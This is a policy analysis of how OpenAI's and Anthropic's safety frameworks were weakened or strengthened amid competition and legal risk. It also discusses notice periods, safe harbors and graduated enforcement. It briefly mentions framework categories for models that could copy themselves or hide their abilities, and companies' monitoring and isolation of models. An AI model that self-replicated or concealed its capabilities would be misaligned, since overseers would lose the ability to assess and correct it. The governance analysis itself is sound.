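Critics of enforcement sometimes argue that penalties backfire by leading companies to promise less. Several companies have rewritten their safety frameworks since early 2025, which provides some evidence on whether this happens.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, but stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models are, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

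OpenAI set four conditions for using this clause. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met these conditions, so outsiders could be sure only of the public acknowledgment.

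Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed more. The original 2023 version tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard for the next level so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. It applied that standard to a model the same month. Anthropic said the main dangers at that level didn't depend on an insider stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing shows how a company can change a commitment just before it has to meet it.

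On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it commits to delay development or release only in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
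- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed to match their precautions.

In a close race with a careless competitor, neither commitment applies. That may be the most dangerous case, although Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The company kept its existing safeguards. It now also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and has a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

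Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests could no longer show that a model was safe but couldn't show that it was dangerous either. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On this last point, Anthropic cited the think tank RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

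Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They note that the older policy already had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that because crossing a threshold would trigger costly safeguards or a pause, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it. A fine for breaking the policy would strengthen that incentive. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody will keep, but they fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

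Frameworks have also become stronger in some ways. OpenAI began rewriting its framework again in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes stronger monitoring and more secure research environments.

### Legal risk and competition

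The companies mostly blame competition for the weaker promises. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's clause explicitly refers to what other developers do. A company might prefer to give this reason even if its lawyers had asked for the change, so the explanations alone don't establish why the promises were weakened.

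When OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, no American law required a company to follow its safety framework, and no government had sued one for breaking it, so fear of liability could hardly have been the main cause. That fear is harder to rule out for Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law allows California to fine a company for breaking its framework.

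Anthropic's changes still fit competition better than fear of lawsuits. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would publish fewer facts that a prosecutor could check, but Anthropic promised to publish more. The commitment it gave up was one that could have made it fall behind its competitors. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They would have little need for an exemption if competition weren't keeping them from slowing down. The administration suspects that they want protection from smaller competitors, and Ferguson has questioned their sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

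Legal risk has had a more visible effect on where companies put their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep documents written for regulators separate from those setting out their wider ambitions. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents when they differ from its voluntary policy, and cites California's SB 53 as an example. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework that focuses on "specific regulatory obligations" under California's law and the EU's AI Act.

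That division could weaken SB 53. If the duty to follow a framework covers only the document a company writes for regulators, breaking a promise in the other document may carry no fine. California might argue that both meet the statute's definition of a framework. In any case, a misleading statement in either could still lead to a consumer-protection suit.

So far, lawsuits haven't stopped companies from describing their safety work. Two days after California sued OpenAI, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it isolates and monitors models. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes safety standards that all developers would share. Two weeks is too short to prove much, and a judgment against OpenAI might make its lawyers more cautious.

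If competition is the main reason companies miss their commitments, whom a government penalizes matters as much as how severe the penalty is. Fining one company for meeting its commitments late gives it another reason to commit to less than its competitors do. Holding every developer to the same minimum requirements removes some of the advantage of committing to little.

### Notice, safe harbors and graduated penalties

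One remedy is to require companies to give notice before they weaken a promise. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework. Anthropic publishes its changes on or before the day they take effect. Under either rule, a company can relax a safeguard and release a model that depends on the change on the same day. Requiring 60 days' notice would give customers and officials time to object. A government could also ask companies to keep applying the old rule to models already in testing. The notice requirement would need an exception for changes that make safeguards stricter, since delaying those has no benefit.

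A safe harbor reduces penalties for companies that take specified precautions or report their own failures. Wilf-Townsend discusses one version, in which a developer accepts outside audits in return for limits on its liability. But the developer could hire a lenient auditor and get the protection without rigorous scrutiny.

The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is more carefully limited. A company that finds its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation within 21 days and normally fixes it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and the agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. This removes the gain from the breach and makes reporting a violation cheaper than hiding it. The FTC could adopt a similar policy for AI safety reports without a new law, but it couldn't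 prevent a state or a customer from suing.

Graduated penalties address the risk of punishing too early or too late. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid" in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and, if a company still won't comply, moves up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking its license. They argue that punishing a cooperative company immediately makes it defensive, while persuasion alone lets a cynical one take advantage. Most cases stay near the base, but only because companies believe the regulator will impose harsher penalties if it has to.

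For a signatory with no auditor on 1 January 2027, a pyramid built from existing American powers might look like this:

1. The task force privately asks the company for an explanation and a new date.
2. If the company misses that date, the task force names it publicly.
3. The FTC orders it to report on its audit arrangements, or demands its documents.
4. If the documents show that the company misled customers, the FTC or a state sues and seeks an order requiring an audit.
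5. If the company disobeys the order, a court fines it for each day of delay.
6. Federal agencies consider debarring it.

The task force, the FTC, the states and the agencies that buy AI would each control part of this pyramid, and nobody can make them all act in the right order. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach also depends on companies knowing that cooperation will keep them near the base, but the government started near the top with Anthropic when it excluded the company from Pentagon work and halted its models.

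Friendly officials could also stay at the first step indefinitely. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, so that the groups could object to a bad bargain. The task force could also set a limit, such as 30 days at each of the first two steps, and publish it in advance. But it still could not go past the third step against a company that had misled nobody.
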